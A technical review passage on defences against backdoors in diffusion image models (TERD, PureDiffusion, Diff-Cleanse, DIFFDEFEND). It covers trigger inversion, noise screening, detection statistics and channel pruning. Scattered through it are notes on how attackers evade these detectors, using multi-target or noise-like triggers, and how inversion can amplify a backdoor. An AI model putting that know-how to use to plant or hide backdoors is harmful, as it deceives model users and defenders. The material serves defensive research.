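### Second stage: letting the pattern produce its own target

If the first stage ends near the true trigger, the defender can add the recovered trigger to the starting noise, and the model should generate the target image. The defender can then replace the random stand-in with that image.

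A thousand denoising steps would make this too slow, so Mo and colleagues use the DDIM sampler, which skips most of the timesteps and generates each picture in ten steps. Every step is differentiable, so the defender can calculate how changing any value of r̂ would change the finished picture. The gradient accounts for both the change in r̂ and the resulting change in the picture. For continuous-time models, the Heun sampler, which is also fast, serves the same purpose.

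Write Φ(r̂) for the picture. This second stage, trigger refinement, applies the two-noise loss at both ends of the process and averages the results:

- Near the final timestep, the input is a·Φ(r̂) + b(t)·ε + r̂, the same as in the first stage except that the generated picture has replaced the random one.
- Near timestep 0, within the first 1% of the process, the input is approximately Φ(r̂) alone, since the noisy image there is almost the target itself and the trigger has faded out.

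The formula that Mo and colleagues print for the second input needs correcting because it contains no noise, which would make the two inputs that the loss compares identical. The network's outputs would then cancel, and only the loss's reward for size would depend on r̂. Their algorithm listing derives a separate input for each noise draw, which suggests that the formula should include the small noise term b(t)·ε. With this term included, the early timesteps test how accurately the network can identify the small amount of noise in the generated picture. It should do this well on a target that it saw throughout backdoor training and less well on the poor picture that a wrong pattern tends to produce.

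The second stage lasts 1,000 updates. It depends on the first stage coming close enough to the trigger, because the defender can't independently check the generated picture. Truong and Le point out in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that TERD assumes this picture is the true target. If the first stage ends at a pattern that doesn't activate the backdoor, the second stage refines that pattern using the wrong picture.

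### Screening the starting noise

A service that accepts starting noise from its users can use r̂ to screen it. Ordinary noise comes from N(0, I) and triggered noise from approximately N(r̂, I). The defender computes the probability density of the submitted noise z under each distribution and rejects z if the density is higher under the triggered distribution. For TrojDiff, the triggered distribution uses the recovered γ for its spread.

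When the spreads are equal, most of the terms in the two densities cancel, and the rule simplifies to rejecting z if r̂·z > ‖r̂‖²/2. The product r̂·z is found by multiplying the two arrays value by value and adding the results, and it measures how much of the pattern is in the noise. For ordinary noise, it averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖r̂‖, so the threshold is ‖r̂‖/2 standard deviations above the average. If ‖r̂‖ = 24, the threshold is 12 standard deviations above the average, and a false alarm would practically never happen.

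The rule also tolerates an inaccurate r̂. Noise that carries the true trigger r gives an average sum of r̂·r. This average exceeds the threshold whenever r̂ is closer to r than the all-zero pattern is, which means the trigger distance is smaller than the length of r. The rule then catches most triggered inputs. A poor r̂ will still let some through, because how far the average exceeds the threshold depends on the quality of r̂.

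Mo and colleagues tested the screening on 50,000 draws each of ordinary and triggered noise. For every attack, it flagged all the triggered draws and none of the ordinary ones.

### Judging the model from the pattern

To judge whether the model is backdoored, TERD measures the KL divergence between N(r̂, I) and N(0, I). Each pixel value r̂_i contributes r̂_i²/2 to the divergence. Mo and colleagues summarise these contributions by their mean and variance over the whole image.

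TERD uses both the mean and the variance of the divergence because a trigger can be a concentrated patch or a faint pattern across the whole image. Suppose the search recovers a patch with the value 1 on 14 × 14 = 196 of an image's 1,024 pixels and zeros elsewhere. The divergence is 0.5 inside the patch and 0 outside, which gives a mean of 0.096 and a variance of 0.039. If the search instead recovers a faint trigger with the value 0.3 everywhere, the divergence is 0.045 at every pixel, so the mean is 0.045 and the variance is zero. A test that used only the variance would miss this second trigger. The recovered γ gives further evidence of a TrojDiff backdoor, because narrowing the noise to γ = 0.6 adds 0.19 to the divergence at each affected pixel, whatever the trigger looks like.

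A clean model should score close to zero on both measures. How close it has to be depends on the triggers the defender wants to catch. A perfectly recovered 4 × 4 patch of value 1 has a mean of 0.008 and a variance of 0.004, and an attacker who scales a trigger down reduces both numbers further.

As with Elijah, the defender can set the boundary in two ways. The first is to train a single-layer classifier on the two measurements from known clean and backdoored models. Mo and colleagues trained theirs on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all 50 made using BadDiffusion with a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target. The second way needs only clean models. The defender runs the search on each one, calculates the mean and standard deviation of each measurement, and flags any suspect model more than three standard deviations above the mean on either. Mo and colleagues used 100 clean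 models for this.

The test doesn't use generated images, so it still works when the target is a whole class of pictures. It can also work when r̂ is too inaccurate to produce the target, as long as the search ends well away from zero on backdoored models and near zero on clean ones.

### What Mo and colleagues found

TERD's tables swap the usual meanings of true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). TPR normally means the detection rate, which is the share of backdoored cases that a detector catches. In TERD's tables, the detection rate is labeled TNR, and TPR is the share of clean cases that the detector correctly passes. The false alarm rate is therefore 100% minus TPR. Truong and Le use the labels in the usual way in their 2025 retest of TERD, which found much lower detection rates on harder triggers.

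In Mo and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, TERD detected every backdoored model and flagged no clean ones. This held for all three attacks, with both the trained classifier and the clean-only thresholds. They tested 100 clean models and, for each attack, 120 backdoored ones, 20 for each of six trigger-target combinations. The triggers were a grey box and a stop sign for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, and Hello Kitty and a checkerboard patch for TrojDiff. The TrojDiff targets were horses, handwritten sevens and Mickey Mouse.

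A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 clean models could still plausibly raise false alarms on as many as 3% of clean models. Mo and colleagues also don't say whether the 100 clean models they tested were different from the 100 they used to set the clean-only thresholds. If they were the same, few could have exceeded a limit calculated from their own scores.

The recovered patterns were less accurate than the detection rates suggest. The average trigger distance was 20.69 for BadDiffusion, 4.26 for TrojDiff and 30.03 for VillanDiffusion, all lower than what Mo and colleagues measured for Elijah. The TrojDiff result is a close match, given that a Hello Kitty image at 40% strength can have a length of up to 22. The other two distances are about as large as a whole trigger, since an all-zero pattern is 24 away from the 14 × 14 patch in the example above. They show that the search moved away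 from zero, which is all the model test requires, but not that r̂ is an accurate copy of the attacker's pattern.

Detection rates were also perfect on larger images. Mo and colleagues tested TrojDiff on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and the other two attacks on CelebA-HQ. They reused the classifier and thresholds from CIFAR-10, which works because a mean and a variance don't depend on the number of pixels. A defender could therefore collect the reference models at 32 × 32 pixels, where training takes much less compute. The rates were also perfect when they used VillanDiffusion to backdoor score-based models, which are closely related to diffusion models, and consistency models, which learn to generate an image in one or a few steps.

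TERD also caught every backdoor with trigger sizes of 4 × 4, 8 × 8, 11 × 11 and 14 × 14 pixels and with poisoning rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Below 2%, the backdoor did not form. These tests do not show how well TERD works on more complicated trigger shapes.

### What each stage contributes

Mo and colleagues tested whether both stages were necessary by running the search with only one, using that stage's loss for all 4,000 updates. The table shows averages over the three attacks, converted to the usual terms.

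| Version of the search | Trigger distance | Triggered inputs detected | Backdoored models detected, trained classifier | Backdoored models detected, clean-only thresholds | Clean models flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation only | 21.90 | 94.44% | 88.89% | 88.89% | 66.67% |
| Refinement only | 23.56 | 89.19% | 77.78% | 83.33% | 0% |
| Both | 18.33 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

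The false alarm rates in the last column are the same for both ways of judging a model. None of the three versions rejected any ordinary inputs.

Mo and colleagues attribute the weakness of estimation alone to randomness from the stand-in image. Refinement alone is hard when the search starts from a random pattern that produces no recognisable target, because the gradient has to pass through the network many times. Starting from a rough estimate avoids this problem.

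Estimation alone wrongly flagged two thirds of clean models, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The model test assumes that the search on a clean model ends near zero. With the first-stage loss alone, the search evidently ended far enough from zero to look like an attack in most cases, so the assumption did not hold for that loss in this experiment. A rate of exactly two thirds, averaged over three attacks, would be consistent with misjudging every clean model in two set-ups and none in the third, although Mo and colleagues don't give the separate figures. They also don't say whether they recalculated the thresholds for each version of the method, and outdated thresholds could account for some of the errors. Whatever the cause, the complete method's low false alarm rate comes from refinement.

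### Time

On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, the complete search took 11 minutes for a BadDiffusion model, 15 for TrojDiff and 24 for VillanDiffusion. Training these models from scratch on CIFAR-10 took between 30 and 54 hours on the same card, so the search adds less than 1% to the training time. Refinement, the second stage, takes most of the computation even though it makes fewer updates, because each update needs about fourteen network evaluations, compared with two in the first stage. Ten of the fourteen are for the sampler and two are for each end of the process, and the gradient has to go back through all of them.

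After the trigger is inverted, judging the model from it took less than a thousandth of a second, and screening one input took less than three thousandths, which is fast enough for a service that handles requests as they arrive.

Setting clean-only thresholds from 100 reference models takes longer, because the defender has to run the search on every one. At 11 minutes each, that comes to about 18 hours, plus the time spent finding or training the models. The defender has to do this only once if the thresholds carry over to later models, as they did from CIFAR-10 to the face datasets.

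## PureDiffusion: following the trigger over many denoising steps

Elijah tests a candidate pattern at the final timestep, and TERD tests it near both ends of the diffusion process. PureDiffusion instead adds the pattern to the starting noise, lets the model denoise for a number of steps, and checks whether the network's output keeps matching the pattern.

The method has two versions. In a short paper from September 2024, Truong and Le analysed one attack, BadDiffusion, and searched for the trigger with a single loss. They measured how well the search recovers triggers but didn't test a detector. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, from February 2025, also covers TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. It adds a second loss and a detector, and its experiments include score-based models.

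### The trigger in every output

For a single step, BadDiffusion's noising process is

x_t = √α_t·x_(t−1) + (1−√α_t)·r + √(1−α_t)·ε.

To undo this step, a backdoored model must remove the noise and subtract ((1−√α_t)/√α_t)·r from the rescaled image, as solving for x_(t−1) shows. The unmodified sampler subtracts only a multiple of the network's output, so that output must contain some of the trigger at every step. The defender can therefore look for the trigger at each step.

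To calculate how much of the trigger the output contains, Truong and Le set the two subtractions equal. The sampler subtracts ((1−α_t)/(√α_t·√(1−ᾱ_t)))·M(x_t, t). If one ignores the noise in the network's output, the result is

M(x_t, t) ≈ λ_t·r, with λ_t = (1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1−α_t).

This is the shift scale λ, written with a subscript because it changes between timesteps. The expression simplifies to √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t), the same scale that BadDiffusion's training loss gives. On Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the scale is 0.50 at timestep 1000, 0.48 at 500, 0.35 at 250 and 0.16 at 100.

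The formula contains the noising schedule but not the trigger or the target. A BadDiffusion model should therefore have the same shift scales whether its trigger is a stop sign or a white square, so a defender can find the scales before knowing anything about the trigger.

### Measuring the scales with a second backdoor

The 2024 paper's subtitle, *Using Backdoor to Counter Backdoor in Generative Diffusion Models*, refers to how Truong and Le obtained the scales in practice. The defender copies the suspect model and plants a new backdoor in the copy, using a surrogate trigger s of the defender's own choice. The defender then denoises an input that carries s and records the network's output at every step. Since s is known, the scale that fits the output best is

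λ_t = (M(x_t, t)·s)/‖s‖²,

where the dot is a sum of value-by-value products, as in TERD's screening rule. If s is a white square and the output contains a white square at half strength, the formula gives 0.5. The noise in the output adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/‖s‖, which is about 0.04 for a single output and a 14 × 14 patch with the value 1 in every colour channel.

Truong and Le compared the measured scales for eight combinations of trigger and target. The curves differed slightly but had the same overall shape, as the formula predicts.

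A defender who has the noising schedule can calculate BadDiffusion's scales without planting a surrogate trigger. Truong and Le used this calculation in 2025 in what they call the white-box setting, where the defender has the model's weights and schedule. They kept the surrogate trigger for a gray-box setting, where the defender sees only the starting noise, the partly denoised images and the finished image.

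The method doesn't fit the gray-box setting well. It requires changing the training loss to plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, and computing gradients through the network to improve the candidate pattern. Truong and Le assume that the defender can fine-tune the model on a dataset, but an ordinary fine-tuning service wouldn't let the defender change the loss or compute those gradients.

In both settings the defender also has to assume a particular attack. Backdooring the copy with BadDiffusion gives BadDiffusion's scales, which may be wrong for the original model. The formula for VillanDiffusion includes the attacker's trigger schedule, so a defender can't evaluate it from the model's coefficients alone.

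Truong and Le's formula for TrojDiff gives a scale of about 0.50 at the final timestep if r is the trigger at the strength that appears in the starting noise. The scale should be zero because the attacker's special sampler removes the trigger, but their derivation attributes the removal to the network.

### The multi-timestep loss

Once the defender has the scales, the search for the trigger minimises

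L_MDS(r̂) = E‖M(x_t(r̂, ε), t) − λ_t·r̂‖²,

where MDS stands for multi-timestep distribution shift. The average is over random noise and random timesteps. The notation x_t(r̂, ε) means the image that results when the defender starts from ε + r̂ at timestep T and lets the suspect model denoise down to timestep t.

The model therefore produces its own intermediate images, and the defender doesn't need to know the target or c(t). This requires many more network calls than Elijah makes.

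The loss doesn't fall to zero even for the true trigger, because the output also contains the network's estimate of the noise. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this adds about 3,072 to the squared error, or about 1 per value. A 14 × 14 patch at half strength contributes only 147. Truong and Le treat the noise as negligible. It should add about the same amount to the loss for most candidate triggers, so it mainly makes updates less precise. Elijah reduces this noise by averaging the outputs before the comparison.

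### Fifty steps instead of a thousand

The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step in the search, so the computer must either store each step's intermediate results or recalculate them. Searching over all thousand steps would take too much memory or computation, so both versions of PureDiffusion use only the early steps.

In 2024, Truong and Le drew t from the first 10 denoising steps and used 40 noise draws per update. In 2025, they extended the chain to 50 steps and reduced the batch to 8 draws for this loss. The longest chain in both versions therefore involves 400 noisy inputs to the network (10 × 40 and 50 × 8).

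PureDiffusion justifies starting at the noisy end on the grounds that the shift scales are largest there. But the scales hardly change over the first 50 steps. For BadDiffusion, λ is 0.50 throughout, the same value An and colleagues chose for Elijah. Most of the trigger also disappears later in the process, since the noisy image still contains 99% of it at timestep 950.

Better estimates of λ therefore can't explain PureDiffusion's advantage over Elijah on BadDiffusion models. The advantage more likely comes from the chain of steps. Truong and Le found that the inverted triggers had higher attack success rates when the maximum chain length was greater. They take this as evidence that additional steps give the search more information about the trigger, although the derivation doesn't show why steps with nearly identical scales should help so much.

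Longer chains also take more time. At 50 steps, the search took about 40 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the inverted triggers had an attack success rate of over 80%. Truong and Le don't report how much of this time each of the two losses took. Their standard settings use 530 updates with an average chain of 25 steps, or about 13,000 successive network calls. To finish in 40 seconds, the card would have to make about 330 calls per second and also calculate the gradients, so the measurement may come from a shorter search. Their time estimate also leaves out planting and training a surrogate backdoor.

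*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) calls the network separately at timesteps 1000, 500 and 250 instead of following the chain of denoising steps, and it learns the shift scales together with the trigger.

### A loss based on consistent denoising

The other loss that Truong and Le introduced in 2025 doesn't use λ. When the trigger is active, the model moves towards the same target whatever noise it starts from. If the defender subtracts the noise from the network's output, the remainder should therefore be the same for any two draws:

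L_DC(r̂) = E‖[M(x_t(r̂, ε_1), t) − n(ε_1)] − [M(x_t(r̂, ε_2), t) − n(ε_2)]‖².

DC stands for denoising consistency, and n(ε) is the part of the output that comes from the noise. At the final timestep, n(ε) is the noise the defender drew. For later timesteps, Truong and Le say only that n(ε) is known and depends on the type of diffusion model.

The loss has the same form as TERD's comparison of two noise draws, but PureDiffusion gets its inputs by running the model rather than from a stand-in image. It also omits TERD's reward for nonzero patterns, so it depends on a good starting point.

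The search with L_MDS provides that starting point. It begins from a pattern of Gaussian noise and makes 30 updates at a learning rate of 0.1. The defender then switches to L_DC for 500 updates, with a batch of 16 and a learning rate of 0.5. Truong and Le chose this order because L_MDS tends to find patterns that activate the backdoor reliably, while L_DC brings them closer to the attacker's pattern. They confirmed the difference by running the search with each loss alone:

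| Loss | Uniformity score | Attack success rate | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_MDS only | 0.00069 | 92.75% | 29.82 |
| L_DC only | 0.00125 | 72.89% | 19.33 |
| L_MDS, then L_DC | 0.00062 | 93.12% | 18.26 |

Adding L_DC reduces the trigger distance by 39% but raises attack success by less than half a percentage point. These 500 updates therefore add little if a defender only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor, but they matter more if the defender needs an accurate copy of the trigger, for instance to screen incoming noise.

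L_DC may also explain why PureDiffusion's patterns were accurate on TrojDiff, despite the doubtful scale in L_MDS. For the triggers that come with the attack, the average distance was 6.02, by far the lowest of the three attacks. TERD, which uses a similar loss, was also most accurate on TrojDiff.

### How well the search recovers triggers

The 2024 experiments used BadDiffusion to backdoor DDPM models trained on CIFAR-10. Truong and Le tested ten combinations of trigger and target. The triggers were stop signs of 14 and 18 pixels, a heart, a tree, a house and two warning signs, and the targets were a hat and a cat.

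The inverted triggers produced the target in 88.75% of attempts on average, and in every attempt for four combinations. The lowest rate was 68.75%, for the larger stop sign and for the heart, both with the hat as the target. The rates for individual combinations are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that each trigger was tested on 16 images. If so, one image would change a rate by 6.25 points.

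The recovered patterns themselves were much less accurate. Their distances from the true triggers ranged from 26.9 to 38.8, with the largest for the 14-pixel stop sign. If the stop sign trigger has values between −1 and 1 and zeros outside the sign, its distance from an all-zero pattern is at most 24.2. The all-zero pattern would then be closer to the true trigger than the inverted trigger was, even though the inverted trigger produced the hat in 87.5% of attempts.

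Truong and Le ran 30 rounds of updates in most cases but more for difficult triggers. A defender doesn't know which trigger the model has, so they couldn't directly adjust the number of rounds to suit it.

In 2025 the researchers repeated eight of the combinations with both losses. They also tested the losses on score-based models, which they backdoored with VillanDiffusion. The table gives PureDiffusion's scores.

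| Trigger and target | DDPM: uniformity | DDPM: attack success | DDPM: distance | Score-based: uniformity | Score-based: attack success | Score-based: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (14 px), hat | 0.00061 | 91.32% | 15.63 | 0.00045 | 99.65% | 13.15 |
| Stop sign (18 px), hat | 0.00082 | 69.35% | 26.26 | 0.00042 | 99.12% | 12.21 |
| House, cat | 0.00041 | 99.92% | 12.43 | 0.00040 | 98.67% | 13.68 |
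| Tree, hat | 0.00072 | 88.76% | 23.26 | 0.00056 | 98.18% | 14.91 |
| Warning sign 1, hat | 0.00065 | 89.23% | 14.32 | 0.00079 | 92.54% | 18.44 |
| House, hat | 0.00040 | 98.78% | 12.72 | 0.00062 | 99.34% | 19.88 |
| Warning sign 1, cat | 0.00040 | 99.23% | 12.80 | 0.00997 | 77.79% | 20.02 |
| Warning sign 2, cat | 0.00089 | 78.89% | 22.56 | 0.19895 | 56.23% | 22.68 |

On DDPM models, attack success averaged 89.4%, close to the 89.8% that Truong and Le reported for these eight combinations in 2024. The average trigger distance fell from about 32 to 17.5. This matches the comparison of the two losses, in which L_DC improved the pattern's accuracy more than its effect.

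How hard each trigger is to invert varies by model. The large stop sign has the lowest success rate on DDPM and one of the highest on score-based models. The first warning sign works better with the cat than with the hat on DDPM, but the reverse is true on score-based models. Truong and Le observed in 2024 that some triggers are harder to invert than others, but they didn't identify a reason.

The uniformity scores should be read with some caution. In 2024, the large stop sign had a success rate of 68.75% and a uniformity score of 0.42, which is plausible because five failures among 16 images affect more than half of the image pairs. In 2025, the same trigger had nearly the same success rate on DDPM but a uniformity score of 0.00082. If both 2025 numbers come from the same images, the failures must have looked almost identical to the successes and just missed the distance threshold for success.

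Truong and Le also varied the poisoning rate from 10% to 50%, with the small stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target. The triggers inverted by PureDiffusion and by the other methods worked better at higher rates. Truong and Le describe PureDiffusion's attack success at 10% as "relatively high", but they show the results only as a graph. Earlier tests of other methods used lower poisoning rates, down to 5% for An and colleagues and 2% for Mo and colleagues.

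In nearly half of the cases Truong and Le tested, the inverted trigger worked more often than the attacker's own. They note that an attacker could use the same optimisation to strengthen a backdoor.

### Checking both the images and the pattern

The detector in the 2025 framework runs two tests and flags a model if either test does.

The image test generates one batch of images with the inverted trigger and another from ordinary noise, then calculates the uniformity score of each batch. A model fails the test if the score for ordinary noise is at least five times the score for the trigger. Because the baseline comes from the suspect model itself, the test needs no reference models. Truong and Le chose the factor of five and don't report results for other values.

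The pattern test is TERD's KL divergence test with a threshold set using clean models, so a defender still needs clean models for this half of the detector.

Truong and Le evaluated the detector on 100 clean models from Hugging Face and 200 backdoored models built with the attacks' official code. The experiments mainly used CIFAR-10. The paper reports no results for larger images, which would need considerably more memory for a 50-step chain. The default triggers, such as a grey box or a small stop sign, came with the attacks. The difficult triggers included the warning signs and the larger stop sign.

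| Attack | Triggers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 100% | 0% | 16.80 |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 92.64% | 0% | 17.47 |
| TrojDiff | Default | 100% | 0% | 6.02 |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 98.25% | 0% | 6.66 |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 100% | 0% | 25.54 |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 76.20% | 4.26% | 17.74 |

These detection rates are higher than the ones Truong and Le measured for Elijah and TERD in the same experiments. But PureDiffusion still missed almost a quarter of the VillanDiffusion models with difficult triggers. Inaccurate trigger recovery doesn't explain these misses, since the average trigger distance was lower for the models with difficult triggers than for those with default triggers, all of which PureDiffusion detected.

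The two tests are meant to cover each other's weaknesses. Suppose that a backdoored model has three targets and produces each of them a third of the time. Two images then show different targets in two thirds of all pairs, so the uniformity score stays high and the image test can miss the backdoor. An attacker can defeat the pattern test in a different way, by keeping the trigger so faint that triggered noise looks like ordinary noise. Truong and Le tried both kinds of attack:

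| Attack | Measure | Image test | Pattern test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets | Detection rate | 52.46% | 97.11% | 97.92% |
| Three targets | False alarm rate | 6.78% | 1.24% | 1.10% |
| Noise-like trigger | Detection rate | 96.52% | 23.65% | 97.02% |
| Noise-like trigger | False alarm rate | 1.80% | 7.11% | 0.77% |

As expected, each test alone fails badly against one of the two attacks, but using both tests catches at least about 97% of the backdoored models for either attack.

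The reported false alarm rates don't fit the rule that Truong and Le describe. If a model counts as backdoored whenever either test flags it, the combined detector must include every false alarm from both tests. With three targets, its false alarm rate should be at least 6.78%, but the paper reports 1.10%. With the noise-like trigger, the rate should be at least 7.11%, but the paper reports 0.77%. The combined detector may have used different thresholds or different clean models from the separate tests, but the paper doesn't mention either. The effect of combining the tests on the false alarm rate remains unknown until someone repeats the experiment with one fixed set of clean models.

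## Diff-Cleanse and a 2026 method: other signals for the search

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all guide the search with the noise predictor's output at chosen timesteps. A defender can also compare the model's finished images. A trigger with a single target makes these images nearly identical, and *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) bases its search on this loss of variety.

### Searching for a pattern that makes images alike

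In each round, the defender adds the candidate r̂ to a batch of noise and generates a complete image from every draw. CLIP, an existing image-recognition network, then turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. The first part of the loss is

1 − average of cos(z_i, z_j) over all pairs,

where z_i is the embedding of image i and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The loss approaches zero as the images become alike.

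Clean models also have patterns that reduce variety, which Jiang and colleagues call natural triggers. These usually produce plain colours or noise, while an attacker's target is normally a recognisable picture. The second part of the loss therefore penalises images whose entropy H_i, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, lies outside a wide range:

Σ_i [max(H_i − 8.5, 0) + max(0.1 − H_i, 0)].

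During the search, the defender adjusts the weight of this penalty to keep the two parts similar in size.

The method depends heavily on the entropy penalty. Without it, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% for BadDiffusion, from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff. In the failed cases, the search found patterns that produced plain or noisy images. Narrowing the range to between 1.0 and 7.5 made little difference.

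Jiang and colleagues don't define their entropy measure. The entropy of a histogram with 256 brightness levels can't exceed 8 bits, so it would never reach their upper limit of 8.5. They may have counted combinations of the three colour channels instead. An attacker could choose a nearly plain or very noisy target, and the penalty would then steer the search away from the real trigger.

### How much access the search needs

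Jiang and colleagues call this stage Black Box Trigger Inversion, but they assume the defender has white-box access to the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a later defence paper, also lists Diff-Cleanse as a white-box method.

The name may come from the gradient calculation. According to the paper, this calculation uses the noising equation to find how the finished images change with the trigger. Taken literally, this replaces the gradient through the network with a fixed rule linking each pixel of the starting noise to the same pixel of the finished image. The search would then need only a service that accepts starting noise and returns images, whereas an exact gradient would require the weights and a pass back through every denoising step. But the rule would ignore what the network has learned, such as that a patch in one corner produces a hat in the middle. The paper doesn't explain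 the calculation further.

The defender also has to choose a sampler. Jiang and colleagues used a 50-step DDIM sampler for VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff, and the 1,000-step DDPM sampler for BadDiffusion, which doesn't work with faster samplers. TrojDiff normally produces its target only under the attacker's own sampling procedure. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used would have to try several samplers.

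The defender doesn't need to know λ or c(t), and the network doesn't have to return any part of the trigger, as a loss like Elijah's requires. The search also gives the defender images of the suspected target, which Jiang and colleagues consider more convincing than a score alone. But every update requires a full run of the sampler, and the loss has no term that favours the attacker's pattern over another with the same effect.

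### The cluster ratio

Jiang and colleagues use the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio (MSCR) to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The MSCR is the share of generated images in the largest group of similar ones. Two images count as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.9, and the model counts as backdoored if the MSCR is at least 0.5.

Suppose the defender generates 16 images with r̂, and 12 show the same hat while four show unrelated things. The largest cluster has 12 members, so the ratio is 12/16 = 0.75 and the defender flags the model. The four failures affect this ratio less than they would affect an average over pairs, such as Elijah's uniformity score, because 54 of the 120 pairs include at least one of them.

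The printed formula divides the number of similar pairs by the number of images. In this example that gives 66/16, or about 4.1, but a share can't exceed 1. The name and the threshold of 0.5 make sense only if the numerator is the size of the largest cluster.

The threshold is fixed, so the defender doesn't need the reference models that Elijah and TERD require. But a backdoor with several targets could escape detection, as it could with PureDiffusion's image test. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about its own many-target attack but doesn't test Diff-Cleanse on it.

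Jiang and colleagues start from a random Gaussian pattern and allow up to 100 updates with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. They calculate the ratio before each update and stop as soon as it passes 0.5. Stopping early saves time on backdoored models, but the repeated checks give a clean model up to 100 chances to cross the threshold by accident.

For TrojDiff backdoors whose target is a whole class, such as horses, they lowered the similarity cut-off from 0.9 to 0.75 because pictures of different horses are less alike than copies of one picture. A defender wouldn't know when to do this, and using the lower cut-off on every model would make false alarms more likely.

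### Detection on 373 models

Jiang and colleagues ran the search once on each of 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, they varied the poisoning rate from 10% to 90% and the trigger size from 8 × 8 to 18 × 18 pixels. The table's last column shows how often the inverted trigger produced the attacker's target.

| Attack | Models | Detection accuracy | Attack success of inverted trigger |
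|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 95% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 88% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Single target image | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Target class from the training data | 100% | 71% |
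| TrojDiff | Target class from outside the training data | 100% | 73% |

The accuracy figures combine clean and backdoored models, and Jiang and colleagues give no separate false alarm rate. The figures still suggest that few clean models crossed the threshold, despite the repeated checks.

On one Nvidia V100, an older data-centre card, the search took 8.4 minutes for BadDiffusion, 5.2 for VillanDiffusion and 2.2 for TrojDiff. A full 100 rounds on a BadDiffusion model would require 100,000 successive network calls on batches of 100 images. The V100 couldn't make that many calls in 8.4 minutes, so these searches almost certainly stopped early.

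### Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

Diff-Cleanse repairs a model by removing channels, the groups of weights that each produce one feature map inside the network. The inverted trigger helps the defender choose which ones to remove:

1. Build ordinary noisy images, then make a second set by adding r̂ to them.
2. Measure the network's noise-prediction error on both sets and compute the gradient of each error with respect to every weight.
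3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the error would change if that weight were zero. Add up the absolute values of these products within each channel.
4. Remove the channels whose score is much higher on the triggered images than on the ordinary ones.

The second set requires a value for c(t), which the defender doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues assume it rises linearly from almost 0 to 1. They use only timesteps above 950, where c(t) is close to 1 for the known attacks, so the assumption has little effect.

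Diff-Cleanse removes whole channels because a milder form of pruning failed. Zeroing the trigger-sensitive parts of a BadDiffusion model without changing its structure left the backdoor in place in an altered form, and the target even appeared in images generated from ordinary noise.

After pruning, the defender fine-tunes the network for 40 epochs on images that the suspect model generated from ordinary noise. The training loss combines the usual noise-prediction error with a term that keeps the pruned network's output close to the original network's output on ordinary inputs. In a comparison on some of the models, this extra term reduced the drop in image quality by 28% to 44%. Pruning takes about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes.

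Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse's repair with Diff-Pruning, which shrinks diffusion models by removing the channels least important for ordinary images and doesn't use a trigger. Both removed the backdoors almost completely. Attack success fell by 0.78 to 1.00, depending on the type of model. These appear to be absolute differences, so 0.78 would mean that a backdoor worked 78% of the time before the repair and almost never afterwards. Diff-Pruning had to remove 5% to 13% of the channels, while Diff-Cleanse removed 1% to 2%.

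FID rose by an average of 3.5 points with Diff-Cleanse and 6.9 with Diff-Pruning. The inverted trigger therefore mainly helps preserve image quality, since removing enough channels disables the backdoor with or without it. The trigger doesn't have to be very effective for this purpose, since pruning still worked in a separate test with inverted triggers that had a low cluster ratio.

Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest share of channels that removed the backdoor, and they measured removal with the attacker's real trigger. A defender would have difficulty reproducing this choice because they could check only whether r̂ had stopped working.

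Diff-Cleanse also tests an attacker who trains the network to give similar outputs with and without the trigger, so that pruning has less to detect. The method found and removed the backdoor at both penalty strengths that allowed training to succeed. This attack doesn't make the triggered images more varied, which would be a more direct way to evade the search.

### A loss over three timesteps

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, which Yang, Gu and colleagues published in *Applied Sciences* in May 2026, returns to the noise predictor's output. They present their method, DIFFDEFEND, as an improvement on Elijah. They criticise Elijah for inverting the trigger only at timestep T, which makes the result sensitive to randomness at that step, and for training its detector on known backdoored models.

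The first criticism is accurate, although An and colleagues accepted this limit to save computation. The second applies to Elijah's random forest but not to its threshold rule. DIFFDEFEND offers the same two options. Yang and colleagues describe its threshold rule as working "without reference models", but it uses 50 clean models to set the thresholds.

The search uses timesteps 1000, 500 and 250. It learns the pattern r̂ together with a coefficient k_t for each timestep, and minimises

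Loss(r̂, k) = Σ_t ‖E[M(ε + k_t·r̂, t)] − k_p(t)·r̂‖²,

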